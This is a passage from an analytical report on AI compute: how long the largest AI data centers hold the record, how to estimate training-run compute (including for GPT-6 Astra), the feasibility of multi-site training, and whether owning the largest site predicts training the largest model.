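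LineShine performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in the Top500's test, 1.22 times El Capitan's 1.809 × 10¹⁸. A lead of that size equals six months of growth at the 1.45x annual rate of traditional supercomputers, but would equal only two months at 3.3x a year.

These periods on the Top500 depend on when owners submit their machines. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes LineShine as a previously unlisted system, so it may have been running for some time before June. El Capitan may therefore have been the largest system for less than its 19 months at No. 1.

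A list that appears only in June and November also misses short leads. If Epoch AI's record had been published on the same dates as the Top500, Colossus 1 would have been first in November 2024 and June 2025, Fairwater Atlanta in November 2025, and Colossus 2 on both lists in 2026. New Carlisle would never have ranked first, although by the revised estimates it led for 286 days in total, almost as long as Colossus 1.

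The rest of the Top500 now changes very slowly too. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. At that rate, a system would stay on the list for an average of 500 ÷ 27 ≈ 18.5 editions, or about nine years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number to AI data centers, which are absorbing much of the new hardware.

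### How fast a former leader falls

A system can remain one of the largest after it loses first place. Colossus 1 stayed in the top ten for more than a year after New Carlisle passed it. The table shows how many sites passed Colossus 1, based on Epoch AI's June data and the newer revisions.

| Date | Site that passed Colossus 1 | Rank of Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | 2 |
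| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 3 |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 4 |
| 18 January 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 5 |
| 16 April 2026 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 6 |
| 17 May 2026 | Google Pryor (North) | 7 |
| 23 May 2026 | Stargate Abilene | 8 |
| 18 September 2026 | Amazon Madison | 9 |
| 2 October 2026 | DayOne Nusajaya | 10 |
| 1 December 2026 | Google Fort Wayne | 11 |

Colossus 1 left the top ten about 27 months after it took the lead and 17 months after it lost the lead. The dates for Madison and Nusajaya are projections from June, and if either site is late, Colossus 1 may still be tenth. It could also have dropped out earlier, because Epoch AI has added more sites to its database since June. These figures don't account for the weeks in autumn 2025 when Colossus 1 was smaller and several sites were about level with it.

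Sites that did not expand fell down the ranking faster. Papillion stayed at 80,000 H100-equivalents and was in eleventh place by 1 October 2025, less than 14 months after the start of the record. Project Osmium entered in second place in March 2025 with 150,000 H100-equivalents and left the top ten in January 2026, after less than 11 months. Colossus 1 lasted much longer because it grew to 2.76 times its original size. That expansion equals ln 2.76 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.85 years, or ten months, of growth at 3.3x a year.

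The older cluster dataset gives a similar average. In it, 57 systems entered the top ten in about 6.2 years, or 9.2 a year, so each stayed for an average of 10 ÷ 9.2 = 1.09 years, or 13 months. This average covers all owners, and companies' systems probably dropped out sooner toward the end, when the largest were growing fastest. Exact ranks are harder to work out from the public version of the dataset because Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. The dataset also has no exit dates for systems that were still in the top ten in early 2025.

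Falling below 1% of the leader, the minimum size for a new system in the study by Pilz and colleagues, takes much longer. A system that opens at the same size as the leader and never expands reaches 1% after ln 100 ÷ ln g years:

- 5.0 years if the record grows 2.5x a year
- 3.9 years if it grows 3.3x a year

Counting its expansions, Colossus 1 would reach that point around the middle of 2029 at a growth rate of 3.3x a year. Summit lasted longer because the record grew slowly in its early years. In March 2025, more than six years after the start of the dataset, Summit still had 1.7% of Colossus's performance.

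A system can be far above 1% of the largest system's size and still have no chance of taking the lead. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That was 7% of Colossus 2's size as estimated at the time, or 5.5% under the revised estimate. Horinger reached this size in August 2026, almost exactly two years after Papillion held the world record with 80,000.

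Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 fourteen months later, or 3.4x a year, about as fast as the record. But a site that grows at the same rate as the record stays the same number of years behind it. Even if Horinger grew 6.6x a year against the record's 3.3x, an 18-to-1 gap would only halve each year, so closing it would take more than four years (ln 18 ÷ ln 2). Epoch AI projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

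Part of the gap comes from Huawei's less efficient chips, since Horinger has 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2. Other Chinese sites are somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 108,000 H100-equivalents for a site possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the June data list an Alibaba site with about 130,000. Both have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

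## Working out how large a training run a system allows

The size of a training run is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they spend on it:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

This method gives about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days for Colossus 2, the largest AI data center at the end of November 2026. That is roughly ten times the largest published estimate of training compute for any model so far.

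### What to put in for each term

If the run uses 8-bit numbers, the number of H100-equivalents times 1.979 × 10¹⁵ can replace the first two terms. The H100 and the GB200 are half as fast with 16-bit numbers. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, notes that Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and takes this as a sign that even the largest models will train at 8 bits. Developers often don't disclose which precision they used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 16 bits for the models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, unless the developer said otherwise. Only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, had a stated precision of 8 bits.

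Utilization is below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because runs stop when hardware fails. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%, as does Nesov. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. That range is probably too low for the largest US systems because it is for the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections.

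Utilization falls further in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating these attempts uses the chips' arithmetic circuits less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for this stage in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. Developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning in recent years, so 40% for a whole run is now somewhat optimistic.

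Three to seven months is a realistic length for a large training run today. Training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Pre-training for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lasted from about January to July 2026, according to *GPT-6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect.ai. OpenAI has not confirmed those dates.

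A second method avoids the utilization term. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that produce the model's prediction, and the other four go into working out the corrections. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. Nesov's hypothetical 2026 model has 1.3 trillion active parameters and trains on 160 trillion tokens:

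6 × (1.3 × 10¹²) × (1.6 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

He gets 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations from the hardware formula with 200,000 H100s, three months and 40% utilization. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's estimates. Developers of leading models rarely publish the number of parameters or tokens, so the hardware formula is often the only option.

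### Colossus 2 as an example

Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilization and 8 bits:

1,475,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 = 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP a day, which makes other cases easy to work out.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Whole site, 8-bit, 40% utilization, 100 days | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
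| 16-bit instead of 8-bit | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the site | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 50 days | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| All three of these changes together | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 60 days at 40% utilization, then 40 days at 10% | 7.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 180 days | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

Halving any term halves the result, so three ordinary changes of that size reduce it by a factor of eight. A training run could realistically have only half the site, because several companies share Colossus 2.

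The errors multiply too. The size of a record holder is uncertain by a factor of about 1.3. Denain and Wu's range of 15–35% extends a factor of 1.5 either side of its midpoint and covers the middle 80% of the values they consider plausible. If the two errors are independent, the combined factor is about 1.65, not counting uncertainty about precision or run length. An estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP should therefore have no more than one significant digit.

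Lee's result can serve as a check on the formula. He calculated in December 2025 that Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month at 16 bits. The formula gives 18, using the 370,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI later listed for the site, 40% utilization and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Lee must have used a higher utilization, about 51%, or a larger estimate of the site. With the same utilization and FLOP figure for GPT-4 that gave 18, Colossus 2 could do about 72 such runs a month.

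A run can hit other limits, such as the supply of training data, before it reaches the size the formula gives. Nesov assumes developers have at most 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data. With his ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 3.7 trillion active parameters and 450 trillion tokens. The developer would have to repeat data or train a larger model than is ideal, and would get less out of each operation.

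### The largest runs so far

GPT-6 Astra has the highest published estimate of training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026. The older OpenAI figures in the table below come from Bhatia (2026), *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, an Italian version of a New York Times article. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI. The last column assumes 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

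| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 37 minutes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9 days |

These estimates are much less certain than the sizes of the data centers. Epoch AI's 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". An estimate based on the size of a data center would usually count as "likely".

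The list also lacks estimates for about half of the models that Epoch AI considers notable, including many of the newest. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, and none are for Anthropic's. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would put it ahead of Astra. This is a guess from a general calculation based on the hardware Anthropic could use.

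So nobody can say for certain whether a run has passed 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra's estimate is 6% below that threshold, a gap far smaller than the estimate's margin of error. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether a run would pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

More is known about the hardware behind Astra than about most recent models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that training Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). (The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs at 72 per rack.) The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) that pre-training took place at the Stargate site in Texas. Brockman's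 figure and this location fit Epoch AI's estimate that Abilene had 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 to late May 2026, which equals about 99,000 GB200 chips.

These details provide a check on the estimate of Astra's training compute. If 100,000 GB200s had trained for six months at 8 bits and 40% utilization, the run would have reached 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the published figure. Reaching only 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would imply 12% utilization, or 24% if the chips used 16-bit numbers. The 24% figure is within Denain and Wu's range. The run may also have used all the chips for only part of the six months, or the published figure may be too low.

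### The tenfold margin

Pilz and colleagues compared the largest training runs with the largest company systems of their day. For each run, they rearranged the formula to find the peak performance it needed:

performance needed = training compute ÷ (0.40 × seconds)

The length of each training run is the reported figure where there is one and otherwise an estimate from a trend. Subtracting that length from the model's publication date gives the run's start date, so that each run is compared with the systems that existed when it began. Because the training estimates don't include precision, the figure used for each system is the highest of its 32-, 16- and 8-bit performance figures.

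From 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The performance needed grew 3.4x a year, while the systems' performance grew 3.0x. The difference between these rates has a p-value of 0.18, which Pilz and colleagues take to mean that systems kept pace with training runs.

The test is too weak to show that the margin stayed constant. A p-value of 0.18 for the difference between the two growth rates implies, with 90% confidence, that the annual growth factor for the performance needed was between 0.97 and 1.32 times that for the systems. Over 6.2 years, the margin could have widened by about a fifth or shrunk to less than a fifth of its original size. If both estimated growth rates were exactly right, it would have roughly halved, for instance from 15 to 7.

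The margin also depends on the assumed utilization. If the real average was 20%, the runs needed twice the performance and the margin was a factor of five. The dataset probably misses some large company systems, which would make the true margin wider. The calculation leaves out experiments before the final run, and companies use much of their computing for those and for serving users.

The same method gives a smaller margin for Astra. A run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over six months at 40% utilization needs 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 76,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site in January 2026, New Carlisle, had 470,000, or 6.2 times as many. If the run took 100 days instead, the margin would be 3.4. One model with an uncertain estimate can't establish a trend, but it gives no reason to think the margin has grown.

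Comparing a model with the largest system on its release date is a common mistake. By September 2026, Colossus 2 had at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the same calculation would have given Astra a margin of about 15. More than half of that margin comes from construction after the run began.

### How longer runs added to growth

Training compute has grown faster than the systems because runs have also become longer. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 4.2x a year for the largest models between 2018 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. Company systems grew by 3.0x a year at their best precision and runs became 1.4x longer each year, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2. The growth of the systems splits further into the number of chips and the performance of each chip:

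| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | Share of growth on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.83x | 42% |
| Better chips, including lower precision | 1.65x | 35% |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 23% |
| Together | 4.2x | 100% |

The exact match is partly luck. With the 3.4x growth in performance needed, the product is 4.8x, near the top of the interval.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, more than the 23% in the table. To account for a third of 4.2x annual growth, runs would have to become 1.6x longer each year, but Epoch AI's own estimate since 2020 is 1.4x, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. That estimate comes from 38 language models that were among the five largest when they were published. For recent years, a share between a fifth and a quarter seems safer.

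### Why runs can't keep getting longer

If the length of training runs kept growing by 1.4x a year, a three-month run in 2025 would become a 16-month run in 2030 (3 × 1.4⁵ = 16.1). Epoch AI's trend is higher and would reach 17 months by May 2029. Long before runs reached that length, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best model by a certain date. A run of T years has to begin T years before that date, with the chips and training methods available then. If a dollar buys g times as much effective computing each year, an earlier start reduces the rate by a factor of g^T, while the longer run adds more time. The total effective computing is therefore proportional to:

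T × g^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI uses growth rates of 1.35x a year for hardware performance per dollar and 3x a year for algorithmic progress, which means a developer needs a third as much computing each year for the same result. Multiplying the two rates gives g = 4.05 and T = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median. Its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2x to 6x.

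Better methods affect the best length for a training run far more than better chips do. If only hardware improved, the best length would be 1 ÷ ln 1.35 = 3.3 years, and no developer's runs would come close to that.

The limit is also a soft one. The table shows how much effective computing runs of other lengths achieve, compared with the best length.

| Length of run | Effective computing relative to the best length |
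|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 16 months | 79% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A six-month run gives up only about 6% compared with a nine-month run, so a company with impatient customers has little reason to train for the full nine. A 16-month run loses about a fifth, and the developer would also have to pay for the extra months.

The calculation assumes that a developer can't adopt improvements during a run, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort. Its main estimate therefore ignores growing budgets, which would otherwise be another reason to wait.

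If Epoch AI's trend continues, training runs will reach the length limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies a run of almost seven months for a model released in September 2026, close to what LifeArchitect.ai's dates suggest for Astra. Once runs stop getting longer, the 1.4x growth in run length no longer adds to the growth in training compute. Training compute would then grow only as fast as the systems, unless developers use a larger share of each site or spread runs over several sites.

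### Does training compute still keep pace?

Published growth rates for training compute range from 4x to 5x a year. Our World in Data gives 4.3x for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates 5x for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The record for the largest site has grown by 3.3x a year since August 2024. If training runs also became 1.4x longer each year, the largest sites could support growth of 3.3 × 1.4 = 4.6x a year. This is within Epoch AI's interval for language models, so the long-term trends are consistent.

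The estimates for the largest individual models show slower growth. From GPT-4 to Astra, the record rose 45-fold in just under three and a half years, or 3.0x a year. Most of that came before Grok 4:

| Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9x |
| Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.7x |

If the record for training compute had grown 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have reached 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, more than three times the estimate for Astra.

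The apparent slowdown could be real or an effect of poor data. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4.7. Astra could then have used from 0.4 to 9 times as much compute as Grok 4, a range that includes the 6.4 times expected from growth of 5x a year. Over the longer period from GPT-4, the same errors give a range of 1.9x to 4.7x a year, so growth of 5x is harder to reconcile with the estimates. An undisclosed run larger than Astra's would raise the growth rate.

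OpenAI's own choices also explain part of the slow growth. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this largely to market pressure, which discouraged OpenAI from putting more time and compute into the model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra did.

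None of this suggests that the largest systems are limiting training. The published record has grown more slowly than the largest site since mid-2025, and Astra used a site with about half the computing power of the largest at the time. For a rough forecast, growth of 4x to 5x a year is still reasonable while runs are getting longer, though the recent estimates better support the lower end.

After that, training compute growing 5x a year would gradually use up the margin. If systems grow 3.3x a year and run length stays constant, a tenfold margin would last ln 10 ÷ ln(5 ÷ 3.3) = 5.5 years. The sixfold margin calculated for Astra would last a little over four years.

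### Losing the lead during a run

The largest system at the start of a training run may rank much lower by the end. Fairwater Atlanta took the lead on 14 October 2025 and did not expand for eight months. The table uses Epoch AI's June data to show where a run started there that day would have ranked.

| Time since the start | Sites that had passed it | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | New Carlisle, Prometheus | 3 |
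| 6 months | also Colossus 2 | 4 |
| 7 months and 9 days | also Fairwater Wisconsin and Abilene | 6 |

The record grows 3.3x a year, so a system that doesn't expand has to start at about 1.4 times the trend size to still lead after a 100-day run, 1.8 times to lead after six months and 2.4 times to lead after 8.6 months.

Being overtaken does not slow the run, since the chips keep working at the same speed. But a rival with a larger system can start later and finish first. If the rival's system is r times as large and both use the same share of their site at the same utilization, it needs T ÷ r to match a run of length T. It finishes first if it starts less than

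T × (1 − 1 ÷ r)

after the original run began. With twice the computing power, a rival can start up to three months into a six-month run and still finish ahead.

Colossus 2 shows how quickly a much larger site could catch up. In mid-June 2026 it had 1.112 million H100-equivalents, 4.4 times the 250,000 that Abilene had when OpenAI apparently began training Astra. A company that used all of Colossus 2 from 15 June could have done as much computing by late July, in 41 days, as Abilene could do in six months at that earlier size. The company would also have had better methods, though it might have needed several attempts if it had not yet tried a design at that scale.

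Expansion can offset some of this disadvantage. Abilene doubled to about 510,000 H100-equivalents on 23 May, while Astra was apparently still in pre-training. When a site grows during a run, total training compute is the sum of the formula's results for each stage. For a six-month run from 1 January, using every chip as it became available would have given 22% more training compute than staying with the original 250,000 H100-equivalents. The gain would have been this small because less than a quarter of the run was left when the site doubled.

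## Judging whether the largest system decides who trains the largest model

A company with the largest site can put more closely connected chips into one training run than any rival. If a run has to stay in one place, the size of that site limits how large a model anyone can train. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives practical reasons to keep a run in one place: long links between sites can fail, scheduling and saving progress are harder across sites, and some training methods move so much data that only a single campus can support them. Lee adds that a larger site allows more and larger experiments. Builders seem to agree. Crusoe, a data center developer, designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW.

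This argument assumes that the owner of the largest site uses most of it for one training run and that rivals can't combine smaller sites, but neither assumption was safe by late 2026.

### Owners and tenants

The table lists the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, with Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|
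| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Meta is the only one of these owners without an outside user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One likely reason is that power companies hesitate to sign huge contracts with young companies that could go bankrupt, so both have relied on larger partners. This may change for Anthropic, whose stock market filing includes plans for its own data centers and up to $567 billion of spending on computing, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

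SpaceXAI has not published how much of Colossus 2 each user gets, but prices allow a rough estimate for Reflection, a startup that builds open-source models. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Reflection signed a contract in June 2026 for access to GB300 chips there. FutureSearch puts the contract's price at $150 million a month and Anthropic's rate at about $3,800 per GPU per month. If Reflection pays the same rate, it would get about 39,000 GPUs, or 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the site.

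Cursor, which makes programming software, used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model. SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Cursor, so the two companies may soon count as one user.

Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 matters more for the largest training runs. Anthropic already has New Carlisle, so it would need more than 55% of Colossus 2 for that to be its largest system. A single user would need 69% of Colossus 2 to have more computing power there than OpenAI has at Abilene. Abilene is therefore probably the largest system available to one developer, even though Colossus 2 is the largest overall.

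### How much computing goes into final runs

AI companies spend only a small part of their computing budgets on the final training runs that produce their released models. The rest of their research computing goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. The table combines estimates by Denain and Wu with Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic.

| Company and period | Research and training | Share of that for final runs | Serving users |
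|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | |

MiniMax's share is high partly because of its video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on video. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because experiments often leave chips idle between runs or after failures.

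Most of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024 went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is about four-fifths of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on all final runs.

A final training run takes up a larger share of a company's chips while it lasts than its share of the company's annual compute suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. At a constant growth rate, OpenAI would have had about 200,000 in mid-2024, so GPT-4.5 would have occupied almost a third of its chips for four months.

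Serving users takes a growing share of total computing. At OpenAI it rose from 26% of computing costs in 2024 to about half of computing use in 2025, and at Anthropic it was 40% of costs in 2025. Serving and training can compete for the same chips. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

Figures for reinforcement learning are older and much rougher. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, took between 1% and 30% as much computing as training the models they were built on. That share has grown since then, but this does not necessarily increase the need for one large site, because separate groups of chips can generate the model's attempts at tasks in parallel.

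When OpenAI apparently began training GPT-6 Astra, Abilene had 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 14% of the 1.74 million OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have given Astra more computing power by cutting back on experiments or serving users. But its largest site at the time, Fairwater Atlanta, had only 370,000 H100-equivalents and was shared with Microsoft, so a much larger run would have had to use several sites.

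### Training one model at several sites

The simplest way to split a run between sites is data parallelism, which groups of chips already use within a site. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and the sites exchange their corrections to the parameters after every batch of training data. The exchange must take much less time than processing the batch.

Epoch AI worked through an extreme case of 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber and totaling 10 GW. Together the sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. If each batch has 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites must exchange the data for each update in less than about a quarter of a second.

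Two things determine how long it takes. Light in fiber needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the full 4,800 km. The corrections also take time to transmit. At 16 bits per parameter, they come to 72 × 10¹² × 16 = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Over a link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, that takes 0.19 seconds:

exchange time = 0.024 + 0.19 ≈ 0.22 seconds

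Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but would cost little compared with the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. The server racks would cost another $150 billion.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Beyond a certain point, larger batches add little to what a model learns, and Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller models. The largest batch for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the same run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would have to finish in 14 milliseconds, but the signal delay alone is 24 milliseconds. Sites a few hundred kilometers apart would still meet the limit for signal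 delay, but they would need far more network capacity. Overlapping the exchange with computation would relax both requirements.

Companies have trained large models across multiple data centers for several years, mostly over short or undisclosed distances. Google trained the largest version of Gemini 1.0 this way in 2023, using data parallelism between large groups of TPUs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 also used several data centers, but the distances between them are not public. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the run between nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart, but with a model of only 340 billion parameters.

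Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then moved to more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. Only 11% of the network traffic passed between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages took at least 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 within one.

They also measured what happens when the GPUs can send more data than the link between sites can carry, up to 16 times as much in their tests. They compared data parallelism with pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. Nvidia recommends these two methods for links between data centers because the alternatives exchange data too often.

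| Model tested on the smallest link | Faster method | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 billion parameters, all active | data parallelism | 28% |
| 40 billion parameters in the base version, expanded to 128 "experts" | pipeline parallelism | 49% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts, which are groups of parameters, for each token. With data parallelism, the sites exchange corrections for every expert, so adding experts increases the traffic. With pipeline parallelism, they exchange only intermediate results, whose size doesn't change as experts are added. A company that connects distant sites may therefore have to change how it trains as well as buy more fiber. Li and colleagues tested small models on at most 128 GPUs and simulated larger systems, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier run.

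The network between Meta's regions, which can be more than 200 km apart, loses over 20 times as many data packets as the network inside a building, and delays can reach several milliseconds. Meta still plans to spread future training runs over several regions because no single location has enough power for millions of GPUs.

Other companies were also expanding their networks in 2026. In April, Google introduced Virgo, which connects up to 134,000 chips within a data center, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces innovations in mega-scale networking for the agentic era* (2026). Converge Digest reports that Google's training increasingly spans buildings and even campuses. In November, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) described similar work by Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell on links between regions.

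Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it. A method that works across sites also works within one, but the reverse isn't always true.

### Record holders and leading models

If having the largest site determined who trained the largest model, the site's owner or main user should usually have had the largest run. The table compares the largest site with the largest run on five dates, counting the run with the highest published estimate as the largest.

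| Date | Largest site | Owner or users | Largest run | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | o1-preview (OpenAI) |
| Mid-March 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | Grok 3 (xAI) or GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | no clear leader |
| Mid-August 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, Anthropic | Grok 4 (xAI) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Late November 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | Grok 4 (xAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
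| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |

The leading models for 2024 and 2025 are those that did best on most major benchmarks at the time. For 2026, they are the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The developer of the largest training run was also using the largest site at most once, in March 2025. The developer of the leading model was using the largest site only in November 2026, when Anthropic was one of four users of Colossus 2. Even then, Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 elsewhere.

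Five cases can't show much. If five companies were equally likely to have the largest run on each date, about one match would occur by chance. But even if the user of the largest site had the largest run half the time, the chance of seeing at most one match would still be 19%. The dates are also not independent, since Grok 4 appears twice. Choosing different dates can change the result. In mid-October 2025, when Fairwater Atlanta had just taken the lead, GPT-5 was still ahead of its rivals, so OpenAI would have counted as a match.

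The table also ignores the months between a model's training and its release. It is fairer to ask where each large run took place and how that site ranked at the time:

- OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 at Microsoft's Goodyear site in Arizona in mid-2024. Epoch AI put Goodyear at 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, well below the record. If the run used 100,000 H100s, though, the site may have been the largest of its day.
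- xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus 1, mostly while it was the largest site.
- OpenAI apparently began training Astra at Abilene in January 2026, when four other sites were larger.

Two of these four runs therefore took place at the record holder, both by xAI on the same machine. This supports the argument more than the table does. xAI owned its largest site and kept it for its own models at the time, which is when site size should matter most.

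How much training a site can do also depends on how well its owner uses it. Baxtel cites a report in The Information that xAI's utilization was around 11%, while competitors reported roughly 40%. At 11%, all of Colossus 2 would do as much training as a site with about 406,000 H100-equivalents at 40%. The 11% figure may include experiments and idle time, so it doesn't necessarily apply to xAI's largest runs.

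### Total computing power as an alternative

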